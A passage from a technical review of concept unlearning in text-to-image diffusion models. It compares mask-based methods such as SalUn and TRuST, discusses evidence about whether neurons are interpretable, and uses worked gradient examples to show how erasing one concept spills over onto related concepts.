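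Wang and colleagues' horse experiment fits the second pattern much better, since most of the damage was to related animals. This suggests that arbitrary mixtures like the cat-and-car neuron are not the main problem, but it isn't proof, because the training objective could have produced the same pattern.

*Concept Acupuncturist* attributes the imprecision of methods such as ConceptPrune to polysemantic neurons, which have several roles, and uses sparse autoencoders instead. It infers this from the fact that existing methods often lower image quality when they remove the target. It does not test whether individual neurons have several roles, and image quality could also fall because an edit is too large or its training objective is not specific enough.

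### Memorised images and the limits of deletion

The most thorough test of whether a diffusion model stores something in a few weights used memorised images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly when prompted with their original captions. Earlier researchers had found small sets of weights whose removal seemed to stop this. One method, NeMo, removes neurons in the value layers of cross-attention. Another deletes individual weights in the feed-forward layers using the Wanda score, as ConceptPrune does.

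Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the memorised images were really gone from the pruned model. They started with the encoding of the original caption, which is the list of numbers that the U-Net receives, and adjusted it directly in 50 small steps to make the model reproduce the memorised image.

With the original captions, the model could still reproduce 20 percent of the memorised images after NeMo and none after the Wanda-based method. With the adjusted encodings, it could reproduce 99 and 72 percent, respectively. The adjustment itself does not seem to have supplied the images, because when Kowalczuk and colleagues applied the same 50 steps to training images that the model had not memorised, the model reproduced almost none of them. Making it produce an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps.

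Kowalczuk and colleagues then compared sets of weights, much as Mansi and colleagues did with cats. For a single memorised image, they produced 100 different encodings from random starting points, all of which made the model draw that image. They ran the pruning methods on each encoding and compared the selected weights using the overlap measure above. For the Wanda-based method, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo seemed more consistent, with an overlap above 0.8 in most layers, but it selected no weights in three of the seven layers, and they counted two empty sets as perfect agreement.

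The sets of weights found for captions of different memorised images overlapped about as much as the sets found for 100 inputs that all produced the same image. So the pruning methods were mostly finding weights that a particular input used, and could not isolate the weights that stored a particular image.

When Kowalczuk and colleagues raised the share of deleted weights from 1 to 10 percent, the Wanda-based method removed the memorised images but badly damaged the model's ability to generate other images. They got better results by fine-tuning all the weights to make the model resist the adjusted encodings. The model then reproduced only 2 percent of the memorised images, and its FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61, perhaps because the training also included ordinary pictures.

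Part of this should carry over to concepts. A set of neurons chosen with a few prompts may block only the route those prompts take, so a model that no longer draws a horse for "a horse in a field" might still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack". But Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing a single memorised image is a different task from removing a concept, and "horse" covers a huge variety of images. An ordinary user also couldn't type in their encodings, because these don't correspond to any text. The experiments mostly test whether removal is complete, and don't show which other concepts use the deleted weights.

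One could easily repeat their comparison of weight sets for concepts by selecting neurons for "horse" from several prompts, doing the same for "donkey", and comparing the overlaps. If the neurons from two horse prompts overlap no more than those from a horse prompt and a donkey prompt, the method has not found neurons specific to horses.

### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

Several studies from 2026 dispute the view that most neurons are uninterpretable mixtures of concepts. The boldest is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata revisits Inception v1, the source of the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with some improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, and now finds 99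 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This suggests that the mixtures came from flaws in an old design and are not inevitable in neural networks.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as a single job and how much weight weak activations are given. Similar results hold for much larger models such as Kimi K3.

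The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), studied another Qwen model in more detail. Most of that model's neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were "genuinely polysemantic". For each word or piece of a word, the researchers switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in the parts of the network they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already found that describing a language model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

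In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be distributed across many neurons even when those neurons are easy to interpret.

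Other researchers are less convinced that the chosen neurons serve only one concept. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Tigges and colleagues' switching-off measurement on 23 open language models. Within each family of ordinary, dense models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word piece. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that suppressing a concept only within a certain range of a neuron's activation did much less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron. That would be hard to explain if each neuron served one concept.

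### What a clean neuron means for horses and donkeys

Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, removing them may not be safe, because a neuron with one job may serve many concepts. Cammarata trained versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones, separate neurons responded to specific cars. By this standard, a neuron that responds to every horse-like animal has one job, but deleting it to remove horses would also damage the network's ability to recognize donkeys.

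Shone and Dunlap give a more extreme example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is easy to describe, but switching it off to make the model forget John the Ripper might also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

Cammarata's 90 percent refers to poles, but deleting a neuron removes both of its poles, which could have different functions. Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent refers to concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment. It doesn't rule out neurons that add different concepts at different times, which are just as much of a problem for unlearning.

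The results also come from language models and an image classifier, not image generators. In the language-model studies from Goodfire and Anthropic, a neuron is a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer. Stable Diffusion has such units, and ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All delete the weights that carry their output, so the new findings are most relevant to those two methods and less relevant to TRuST, which edits attention weights. A diffusion model also runs the same neurons at every denoising step, first to lay out the scene and later to fill in details, so a neuron's role could change between steps.

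If anything, Cammarata's account gives a reason to expect more sharing in Stable Diffusion, because its U-Net has less than 3 percent as many weights as Qwen3-32B. Sizes of such different models are hard to compare, but if neurons in smaller networks cover broader categories, a U-Net neuron is more likely to stand for horse-like animals than for horses alone. A larger image generator might then have separate neurons for horses and donkeys, so the same selection method could do less harm there.

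## How editing a fixed set reaches other concepts

Whether a model keeps the concept of donkeys when it unlearns the concept of horses depends on both which weights the mask lets the training objective change and how the objective changes them.

### SalUn's training step

SalUn builds on random labelling, which trains a model to attach wrong labels to whatever it should forget. In an image generator, the prompt takes the place of the label. Fan and colleagues fine-tune the model to minimise

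$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SalUn}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retained}}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

In the forget term on the left, $z_t$ is a noisy picture of the target. For a horse edit, $c$ is the prompt "horse" and $c'$ is a prompt for something else, such as "church". The term shrinks as the predictions for the two prompts get closer, until "horse" has the same effect on the picture as "church". The term on the right is the ordinary training loss on retained pictures with their correct captions, weighted by $\beta$. It serves as a preservation loss, which penalises changes in how the model handles the concepts chosen to be kept.

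With its mask $m$ already fixed, SalUn repeatedly draws a small batch from the relabelled and retained pictures, computes the gradient of the loss for every weight, and updates only the weights in the mask:

$$\theta_u \leftarrow \theta_u - \alpha\,(m \odot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SalUn}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. On Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues made five passes through the data in batches of eight, with $\beta$ at 0.5.

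To remove nudity, SalUn used 800 pictures generated from "a photo of a nude person" and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The second prompt served as the replacement for the first, and its pictures were the retained data. The preservation loss therefore protected only clothed people, which may help explain why SalUn raised FID so much in Mansi and colleagues' nudity test.

The mask and the training step use different losses. The mask selects weights that affect the noise error on horse pictures, but the forget term measures the gap between two prompts. A high-scoring weight that affects only the grass in those pictures may do little to close the gap, so the mask can fit the edit poorly from the first step.

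The mask also restricts which weights the preservation loss can change. If the edit starts to damage the model's concept of donkeys, training on the retained pictures can repair it only by changing weights that SalUn selected for horses.

### How a step for horses affects donkeys

The effect is easiest to calculate for gradient ascent, a simpler way of forgetting that directly raises the model's loss on horse pictures. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the horse loss for weight $i$, and $d_i$ the gradient of the donkey loss for the same weight. One masked step changes the weight by $\alpha m_i g_i$. For a small step, the donkey loss changes by each weight's movement times its donkey gradient, added up over the weights:

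$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{donkey}} \approx \sum_i d_i\,(\alpha m_i g_i) = \alpha \sum_{i:\,m_i=1} g_i d_i$$

Editing a weight in the mask raises the donkey loss if the weight's horse and donkey gradients have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ. The edit has no effect if either gradient is zero. For the horse loss, the sum over the mask becomes $\alpha \sum g_i^2$, which is never negative.

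Here is an invented example with four weights and a step size of 0.1.

| Weight | Horse gradient | Donkey gradient | Castle gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With no mask, the donkey loss rises by 0.1 × (4×3 + 3×0 + 1×1 + 0×2) = 1.3. A mask that keeps the two weights with the largest horse gradients gives almost the same result:

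| Weights edited | Rise in horse loss | Rise in donkey loss | Rise in castle loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.15 |

The mask freezes half the weights but prevents only 8 percent of the damage to donkeys. Nearly all of that damage comes through weight 1, which is also the most important weight for horses. Weight 4 matters for donkeys, but freezing it prevents no damage because its horse gradient is zero, so it would not have moved anyway. In general, a mask that updates only the weights with the largest target gradients freezes the weights that would have moved least.

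Editing weight 2 alone would raise the horse loss by 0.9 without affecting donkeys. SalUn's score can't identify this option because it doesn't measure the effect on donkeys.

A mask can even increase the damage. If the donkey gradient for weight 3 were −9 instead of 1, editing all four weights would raise the donkey loss by only 0.3, because the change to weight 3 would offset most of the harm from weight 1. The mask would remove this offset by freezing weight 3, and the loss would again rise by 1.2.

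SalUn's experiments on Stable Diffusion used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move almost as far as weights with large ones, so freezing the small-gradient weights has a larger effect than it would without rescaling. Suppose every weight with a nonzero horse gradient moved by 0.1. The horse and donkey losses would rise by 0.8 and 0.4 without a mask, and by 0.7 and 0.3 with it. For each point the horse loss rose, the donkey loss would rise by 0.43 instead of 0.5, which is still a modest improvement.

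### Why similar concepts have similar gradients

In cross-attention, the calculation shows directly why a horse edit is likely to reach donkeys. A word with vector $y$ has the key $yW_k$. If $u$ is the gradient of a concept's loss with respect to that key, and the other words in the prompt are ignored, the sum over the whole matrix is

$$\sum_i g_i d_i = (y_{\text{horse}} \cdot y_{\text{donkey}})\,(u_{\text{horse}} \cdot u_{\text{donkey}})$$

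If the text encoder gives "horse" and "donkey" similar vectors, the first factor is large, so changing the key for one word also changes the key for the other. Whether this damages the donkey concept depends on the second factor, which is positive when moving both keys in the same direction would raise both losses.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a related result for two much simpler models, linear regression with gradient ascent and logistic regression with random labels. In both, the damage that retraining would have avoided falls mainly on examples aligned with the forgotten ones in the model's representation. Neither case involves a mask, so these neighbours can suffer most even without a badly chosen mask.

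In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient product in larger networks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and chose pictures of one class to forget. They then replaced a growing share of these with pictures from the same mix as the retained data. The product of the forget and retain gradients rose with that share, with a correlation of 0.99. In the language model Llama-2-7B, the product was about 50 percent larger when the retained data included paraphrases of the text to be forgotten. Both results support the idea that similar data produce similar gradients, though neither test compared two distinct concepts such as horse and donkey.

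The problem remains when a method selects combinations of weights instead of single weights. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) breaks the unlearning gradient for a weight matrix into directions, each of which changes many weights together. It proves that when the forget and retain gradients conflict significantly along a direction, any update along it that improves one objective worsens the other.

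### When the mask goes out of date

As fine-tuning changes the model, the gradients change too. Suppose the horse gradients in the invented example become 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 0, while the donkey gradients stay at 3, 0, 1 and 2. Weight 3 would then be by far the most important for horses, but the old mask would keep it frozen.

| Weights edited | Rise in horse loss | Rise in donkey loss |
|---|---|---|
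| 1 and 2 (old mask) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 (new mask) | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A single step with the old mask does less damage to the donkey concept than a step with the new one, but it makes little progress on removing the horse concept. If the gradients stayed the same, the old mask would need 18 steps to raise the horse loss by 0.9, and those steps would raise the donkey loss by 2.7. The new mask raises the horse loss by 0.9 in one step, which raises the donkey loss by 0.3.

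So the effect of an outdated mask depends on when the engineer stops training. After a fixed number of steps, the edited model may still draw horses, and it may still draw donkeys fairly well. If training continues until the model can no longer draw horses, the extra steps damage its ability to draw donkeys. A fair comparison of fixed and recomputed masks must measure the damage to related concepts at the same level of removal, not just after the same number of steps.

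The new mask still harms donkeys, because weight 3 affects them as well.

### Limits of the gradient calculation

The calculation treats each loss as linear, which is accurate only for small steps. A weight can have a donkey gradient of zero because it doesn't matter for donkeys, or because it matters a great deal and already has its best value, so that moving it either way would increase the donkey loss. In the invented example, weight 2 has a donkey gradient of zero and moves by 0.3 in the first step. If the second derivative of the donkey loss with respect to that weight is 10, the movement adds ½ × 10 × 0.3² = 0.45 to the loss, which the gradient product doesn't include.

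Training pushes a model's weights towards values where the overall loss is flat. At a perfect minimum, the gradients of all the training pictures would add up to zero for every weight. The horse gradients would then cancel those of all the other pictures, so a tiny gradient ascent step on horses would slightly lower the average loss on the rest, though the loss on donkeys could still rise. If an edit damages almost everything, curvature and large steps are therefore more likely causes than the initial gradients.

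Chen and colleagues say that the error in this kind of approximation is negligible when both the learning rate and the largest curvature are small. One version of their method requires every step to improve performance on the retained data, as calculated from the gradient. On Llama-2-7B, performance on that data still fell slightly, and a lower learning rate fixed this.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a method that projects an update to remove its linear effect on one of the losses. The remaining change in that loss grows with the square of the step size. Halving the step size would therefore cut the remaining damage per step to a quarter, but the edit would need about twice as many steps, so the total would fall by only about half.

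The size of a rise in loss doesn't reliably show how much worse the picture will be. The noise-prediction error on donkeys could rise noticeably while the animal stays recognisable, or a small error could build up over 50 denoising steps until the picture looks like a different animal. The gradient product can help identify which concepts are at risk, but it can't be used to predict how many generated donkeys a classifier will recognise.

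### Evidence that the important weights move

Mansi and colleagues provide the main evidence that masks go out of date in diffusion models. When they recomputed SalUn's score during fine-tuning, the number of neurons it marked changed after every step. They also report that neuron activations and gradient sizes for the target concept changed significantly at each step, and conclude that a fixed choice of neurons becomes outdated early in training.

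A count is weak evidence for this conclusion because it doesn't show which neurons the score marked. Two masks of the same size can have no weights in common. A count can also change while the ranking of the weights stays the same. SalUn's default threshold would always mark half the weights, so Mansi and colleagues must have used another cut-off. They describe SalUn's cut-off as a fixed number. If all the gradients doubled, more of them would pass a fixed cut-off, but the ranking would not change.

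Some of the variation could also be chance. As described, SalUn's score uses a randomly chosen denoising step, so it might give different counts even when the model has not changed.

The number of concept neurons also fell when Mansi and colleagues trained with TRuST's own objectives. It dropped sharply with an objective that directly penalises that number, and gradually with another that makes the model's predictions less sensitive to its weights. But both objectives are designed to weaken the influence of these neurons, so the decline partly shows that the objectives work and doesn't show that other weights took over.

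The overlap between masks from successive steps, measured with the same ratio $J$ as for the cat prompts, would be stronger evidence. Scoring the unchanged model several times and comparing those masks with one another would show how much masks differ by chance. If masks from steps 1 and 100 overlapped much less than repeated masks from step 1, the set of important weights would have changed by more than chance explains.

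Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, computed SalUn's masks for different CIFAR-10 classes in an image classifier and found an average overlap of 0.40. Two random masks that each cover half the weights have an expected overlap of 0.33. About 57 percent of the weights marked for one class were therefore also marked for another, compared with 50 percent by chance. If a horse mask from late in training overlapped with the original horse mask by only 0.40, it would differ from the original about as much as a mask for another class does.

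Chen and colleagues' classifier provides some indirect evidence that the important weights change during training. Over 25 passes through the data, the product of the forget and retain gradients increased. Chen and colleagues suggest that fewer directions remain that improve both objectives. This makes it more plausible that a mask from the start of training becomes a poor guide to which weights are important, but it doesn't identify which weights gained or lost importance.

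### Separating the causes of damage

For a step that follows SalUn's actual loss, the change in the donkey loss is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{donkey}} \approx -\alpha \sum_{i:\,m_i=1} (f_i + \beta r_i)\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the gradient of the forget term and $r_i$ is the gradient of the retained-data term. Shared weights cause damage when moving a weight to remove horses also raises the donkey loss. An outdated mask causes damage when $m$ keeps the edit away from weights that could now remove horses at less cost. A crude forget objective causes damage through $f$, by demanding a broader change than the removal of horses requires. Wang and colleagues also trace damage to overlapping activations, which would remain a problem even with a perfectly up-to-date mask.

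Gradient ascent, the clearest example of a crude objective, rewards any increase in the horse loss without limit, so a model that produces static for every prompt would satisfy it. SalUn's forget term reaches zero once the model makes the same prediction for "horse" and "church". But it compares predictions for the entire picture, so it can change how the model draws legs, fur and fields as well as what makes the animal a horse.

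Fan and colleagues' classifier tests show how much the objective can matter. When they removed one CIFAR-10 class without a mask, accuracy on the remaining training pictures fell to 39 percent with gradient ascent but stayed at 99.9 percent with random labels. Part of the difference may arise because the random-label method also trained on retained pictures, while gradient ascent did not. Adding SalUn's mask to random labelling improved removal, raising UA from 89.3 to 99.9 percent, but did not change accuracy on the remaining pictures.

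Habbati and colleagues isolated the mask's effect more carefully. They applied SalUn's random-label objective to a classifier with SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, or no mask, using the same training schedule and computing budget. All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class. To test whether the class's internal representation had survived, they averaged the features of five pictures from the class and checked whether other pictures of it lay close to that average. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 93.2 percent of those pictures with SalUn's mask, 93.9 percent with a random mask and 93.6 percent with no mask, compared with 41.5 percent in a model retrained without the class.

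Their explanation is that about 92 percent of the squared gradient was in the later layers before masking, so the edit changed mostly the same layers whichever mask they used. But when they froze the final block and the output layer, training still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to between 0 and 4 percent. Apparently, many different sets of weights could meet the objective. If the same is true of diffusion models, an outdated mask might delay removal much less than the invented example suggests.

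These tests measure only whether the forgotten class can still be recovered, so they don't show how neighbouring classes are affected. Habbati and colleagues also explicitly leave open how masks behave in image generators. The choice of weights may matter more in those models, as Fan and colleagues' test with a random mask suggests, but they illustrate this only with pictures from one small model.

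The size of the mask also affects both removal and image quality. In Fan and colleagues' airplane test, allowing training to change 90 percent of the weights removed airplanes but lowered image quality, while allowing it to change only 10 percent failed to remove them. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that SalUn's usual mask, which lets training change half the weights, caused image quality to collapse in models that generate a picture in a single step, and that editing only the top 5 percent of weights fixed this. The smaller mask was still fixed, so the improvement came from editing fewer weights, not from updating which weights to edit.

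Mansi and colleagues' experiment with dogs comes closest to ruling out an outdated mask as the cause of damage to a related concept. They removed "dog" with TRuST, which recomputes its mask after every step, but left out the preservation loss. The edited model also became worse at drawing cats, while mountains and rocks looked unaffected. Since the mask was always up to date, the likely causes are shared weights and the forget objective, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also can't show how often the edit damaged images of cats, because the evidence is a few sample images.

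## Recomputing the neurons during fine-tuning

If the important neurons change as training changes the model, the obvious remedy is to find them again. TRuST, the method of Mansi and colleagues, computes a new mask before every training step, whereas SalUn computes one mask and then trains for more than a thousand steps.

### One step of TRuST

To remove horses, TRuST would start each step by generating a small batch of pictures from the prompt "horse", using the model's current weights. It applies its CLIP-based score to these pictures to mark a set of cross-attention neurons. It then mixes noise into a latent, computes the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, and updates only the marked neurons:

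$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(M_t \odot \nabla \mathcal{L})$$

where $M_t$ is the mask at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The next step begins with new pictures from the updated model, and therefore a new mask.

This makes each fine-tuning step slow, because computing a new mask requires generating complete images, which takes 40 denoising steps in these experiments. Mansi and colleagues report about 16 seconds per fine-tuning step with one of TRuST's two objectives and 23 with the other. SalUn takes about 5.5 seconds per step, calculated from their figures.

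Recomputing the mask also means that the edit is no longer limited to the neurons chosen at the start. A neuron that leaves TRuST's mask keeps the changes it has already received, so the edit can change more neurons than the mask contains at any one step. For example, if three neurons in a 15-neuron mask were replaced at each step after the first, and none ever returned, the edit would have changed 342 neurons after 110 steps. Mansi and colleagues report how the size of the mask changes during training, but not how many different neurons enter it. If a neuron that has left the mask was also important for donkeys, later steps can't undo the change to it unless it enters the mask again.

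The score also changes meaning once the edit starts to work and the prompt "horse" produces pictures without a horse. The gradients then identify the weights that would most change the match between a horseless picture and the word, including weights that could bring the horse back. Editing these weights may remove the concept more thoroughly, but they may not be the ones that carried it in the original model. A change in the mask therefore does not prove that the concept has moved from one group of neurons to another.

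### Penalising the number of concept neurons

TRuST's first objective, the Concept Influence Penalty (CIP), counts the marked neurons and tries to reduce their number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIP}} = \beta \sum_{r \in \{q,k,v\}} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[M_r(c_u)_i = 1\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prev}}$$

Here $c_u$ is the target concept, and $M_r(c_u)_i$ is 1 if the mask marks neuron $i$ in the query, key or value matrices. The factor $\beta$, set to 0.001, controls the strength of the penalty, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prev}}$ is the preservation loss.

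The count as written can't be used for gradient-based training. A slight change to a weight usually leaves every neuron on the same side of the threshold, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a neuron does cross the threshold, the count jumps and has no gradient at that point. Only the preservation loss would update the weights, and it isn't meant to remove the target.

A common workaround replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as a neuron's score passes the threshold. Mansi and colleagues don't describe this or any other substitute, and their results are mixed evidence about whether they used one. One example shows a CIP loss of 0.010000000707805157, which is exactly what 10 times 0.001 gives in single-precision arithmetic. A smooth count would almost never be a whole number, so the loss was probably a plain count of ten neurons. But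 the model changed when they trained it with CIP and no preservation loss, so something must have supplied a gradient. The program may have computed the loss from the plain count and its gradient from a smooth substitute, which is another common technique.

A smooth substitute would normally take a lot of computing resources, because the score is already a gradient and reducing it requires differentiating that gradient through the whole process of generating a picture. But CIP used at most 13.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 50 for TRuST's other objective, which does need second derivatives, so CIP probably takes some shortcut. The shortcut affects spillover because it determines which way each marked neuron moves. Two edits with the same masks can damage the concept of donkeys to very different degrees if they move the neurons differently.

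The count has a second weakness. TRuST marks a neuron when its gradient exceeds the mean by two standard deviations, so the threshold moves with the gradients. If every gradient halved, the same neurons would pass. The count can also fall to zero while the concept's total influence stays the same, as in this invented example with ten neurons:

| | Gradients | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Neurons marked |
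|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | nine of 1, one of 11 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| After | ten of 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The gradients add up to 20 in both rows, but the concept has become evenly spread across the neurons, so none stands out. A fall in the number of concept neurons is therefore poor evidence of forgetting, and only the pictures can show whether the model is forgetting the concept.

### Penalising sensitivity to the neurons

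The alternative objective, Concept Sensitivity Reduction (CSR), needs no count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSR}} = \beta \log \left| \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_u, t)}{\partial \theta} \right| + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prev}}$$

The fraction measures how much the noise prediction for the target prompt would change if the weights changed slightly. CSR reduces this sensitivity, so it weakens the neurons gradually instead of trying to push them below a threshold. Mansi and colleagues call CSR "soft" unlearning and CIP "hard" unlearning.

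CSR has no natural end point because the logarithm keeps falling as the sensitivity approaches zero, so the result depends on when the engineer stops. Like SalUn's score, CSR has the weakness of relying on the noise prediction for the entire picture. Although TRuST uses CLIP to choose which neurons to change, CSR changes them to reduce a sensitivity that also involves the grass and sky.

Neither penalty covers the concepts to keep. The preservation loss does and, as in SalUn, it is the ordinary training loss on pictures of those concepts. Mansi and colleagues include it because many concepts may share weights, so minimising the penalty alone could make the model forget more than the target. They therefore don't rely on the recomputed mask to keep the edit selective.

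The pictures come from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned everyday photographs. The paper describes the set in one place as 1,000 random images and in another as 350 pairs of images and prompts covering 80 concepts.

### Nudity removal in Stable Diffusion 1.5

The main comparison is between methods for removing nudity. The table shows how well each edited model still handled everyday captions. MACE is another method that edits cross-attention without choosing individual neurons.

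| Method | When it chooses neurons | Rise in FID | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 0 | 31.3 | 0.813 |
| SalUn | once | 27.31 | 26.2 | 0.735 |
| ESD | never | 1.47 | 30.7 | 0.805 |
| MACE | never | 0.09 | 29.4 | 0.711 |
| TRuST with CSR | every step | 0.030 | 30.43 | 0.811 |
| TRuST with CIP | every step | 0.016 | 30.95 | 0.808 |

TRuST was also better than the other methods compared at resisting prompts designed to bring the target back. Its advantage over SalUn was very large on everyday pictures, and Mansi and colleagues link this to SalUn's fixed mask.

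But the two methods also differ in their scores, objectives and training length, so the table doesn't show that the fixed mask caused the damage. The results for ESD and MACE also count against this explanation, because neither method looks for concept neurons and both raised FID far less than SalUn did. MACE had the worst TIFA score, so it did cause damage, but it shows that a method can keep FID almost unchanged without recomputing a mask.

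The choice of preservation data may explain much of the gap. To preserve other concepts, TRuST trained on real COCO photographs, and Mansi and colleagues also measured preservation on COCO captions and images. They say they excluded the target concept from the evaluation data, but don't mention excluding the training pictures. When SalUn removes nudity, its preservation data shows only clothed people. A model that keeps training on varied everyday scenes should do better on a test of everyday scenes, whichever mask it uses.

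TRuST's two objectives are too close on FID (0.016 and 0.030) to rank, because FID varied by more than that in separate robustness tests of models edited to remove nudity. Mansi and colleagues report rises of about 0.005 in one case and 0.095 in another, before any attempt to undo the edit. CIP has the better CLIP score, and CSR has the better TIFA score.

The near-perfect preservation also didn't carry over to other models. When Mansi and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.1, FID rose by 4.79 with CIP and 3.24 with CSR. On SDXL-Turbo, a faster variant of SDXL, it rose by 3.10 with CIP and 1.11 with CSR. These rises are still much smaller than SalUn's, but TRuST recomputed the mask at every step in these models too, so recomputing can't explain the difference between 0.016 and 4.79. The settings are one possible explanation, since Mansi and colleagues suspect that CIP's $\beta$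 needed more tuning on SDXL-Turbo.

All these scores are for everyday scenes. For concepts close to nudity, the evidence is a set of sample pictures in which prompts such as "beautiful woman" still produce clothed women who look much as they did before the edit. This is encouraging, but a few samples aren't enough to tell how often the edit changes such pictures.

### SalUn with a recomputed mask

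Comparing SalUn with SalUn++ is a better test of the fixed mask. Mansi and colleagues built SalUn++ by recomputing SalUn's mask at every step. It keeps SalUn's noise-based score, so the two methods come much closer to differing only in whether the mask is fixed.

| | SalUn | SalUn++ | TRuST (CSR) | TRuST (CIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for neurons | noise error | noise error | CLIP match | CLIP match |
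| Mask | fixed | recomputed | recomputed | recomputed |
| Training images | 800 | 800 | 350 | 350 |
| Steps | 1,300 | 900 | 60 | 100 |
| Hours on one GPU | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Recomputing the mask reduced the damage to nearby concepts and cut the number of steps by almost a third, but each step took more than four times as long, so the total time tripled. The reduced damage is the best direct evidence that a fixed mask adds to spillover in a diffusion model. It fits the earlier argument that removing the target with an outdated mask takes extra steps, which keep harming nearby concepts.

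Even so, SalUn++ harmed nearby concepts substantially more than TRuST did. If an outdated mask were SalUn's main problem, updating it should have closed most of the gap. Mansi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the CLIP-based score, and conclude that selective removal needs both that score and a recomputed mask. But TRuST also replaces SalUn's relabelling objective with CIP or CSR and trains on different images, so comparing it with SalUn++ does not isolate the effect of the score.

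Movement of the important neurons is only one possible reason why SalUn++ did better than SalUn. Chance affects SalUn's score, and a fixed mask keeps any bad choices until the end, whereas recomputing the mask limits how long they can do harm. The size of the mask may matter too. If the cut-off is a fixed number and the gradients shrink as the model forgets, the recomputed mask would also shrink, making the edit gentler.

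Two more versions of SalUn++ could separate these explanations. The first would recompute the mask at every step with new random pictures, but always score the original model. If it worked as well as SalUn++, the benefit would come from averaging out random variation, not from following changes in the model. The second would follow the changing model but always mark the same number of weights. All versions should train until they have removed the target equally well.

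TRuST needs a similar test, in which it keeps its first mask throughout and uses the same objective and preservation pictures. Mansi and colleagues report no such run, though it would reveal more about fixed masks than the comparison with SalUn does. The classifier experiment by Habbati and colleagues is a good model because it varied only SalUn's mask. They also scored weights by their average squared gradient, which marked nearly the same weights as SalUn's score, with an overlap $J$ of 0.83 to 0.94. But all their masks were fixed, so their results don't show whether refreshing one would help.

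### The preservation loss and the cat

In the dog experiment described earlier, which used CIP without the preservation loss, recomputing the mask at every step was not enough to protect cats. With the preservation loss, TRuST apparently does better. The 80 protected concepts are probably COCO's standard object categories, which include cats. If so, the loss would train the model directly on pictures of cats while it unlearned dogs. This is sensible, but it directly protects only the related concepts included in the set. COCO's categories contain horses and zebras but no donkeys, so if someone used this set when removing horses, the loss would protect zebras directly, while donkeys would benefit only indirectly, if at all.

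A second experiment suggests that the preservation loss is not always sufficient either. Mansi and colleagues removed "dog" from SDXL-Turbo with both objectives, which include this loss. With CIP, cats were still slightly affected, and FID rose by 5.98. With CSR, FID rose by 1.73, and they mention no damage to cats. The evidence on cats again comes from three sample pictures per concept, so "slightly" is a visual impression rather than a measured rate.

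TRuST recomputes its mask the same way with both objectives, so the difference between the two results suggests that the way the neurons are weakened is a separate source of damage. However, the masks may also diverge once training begins.

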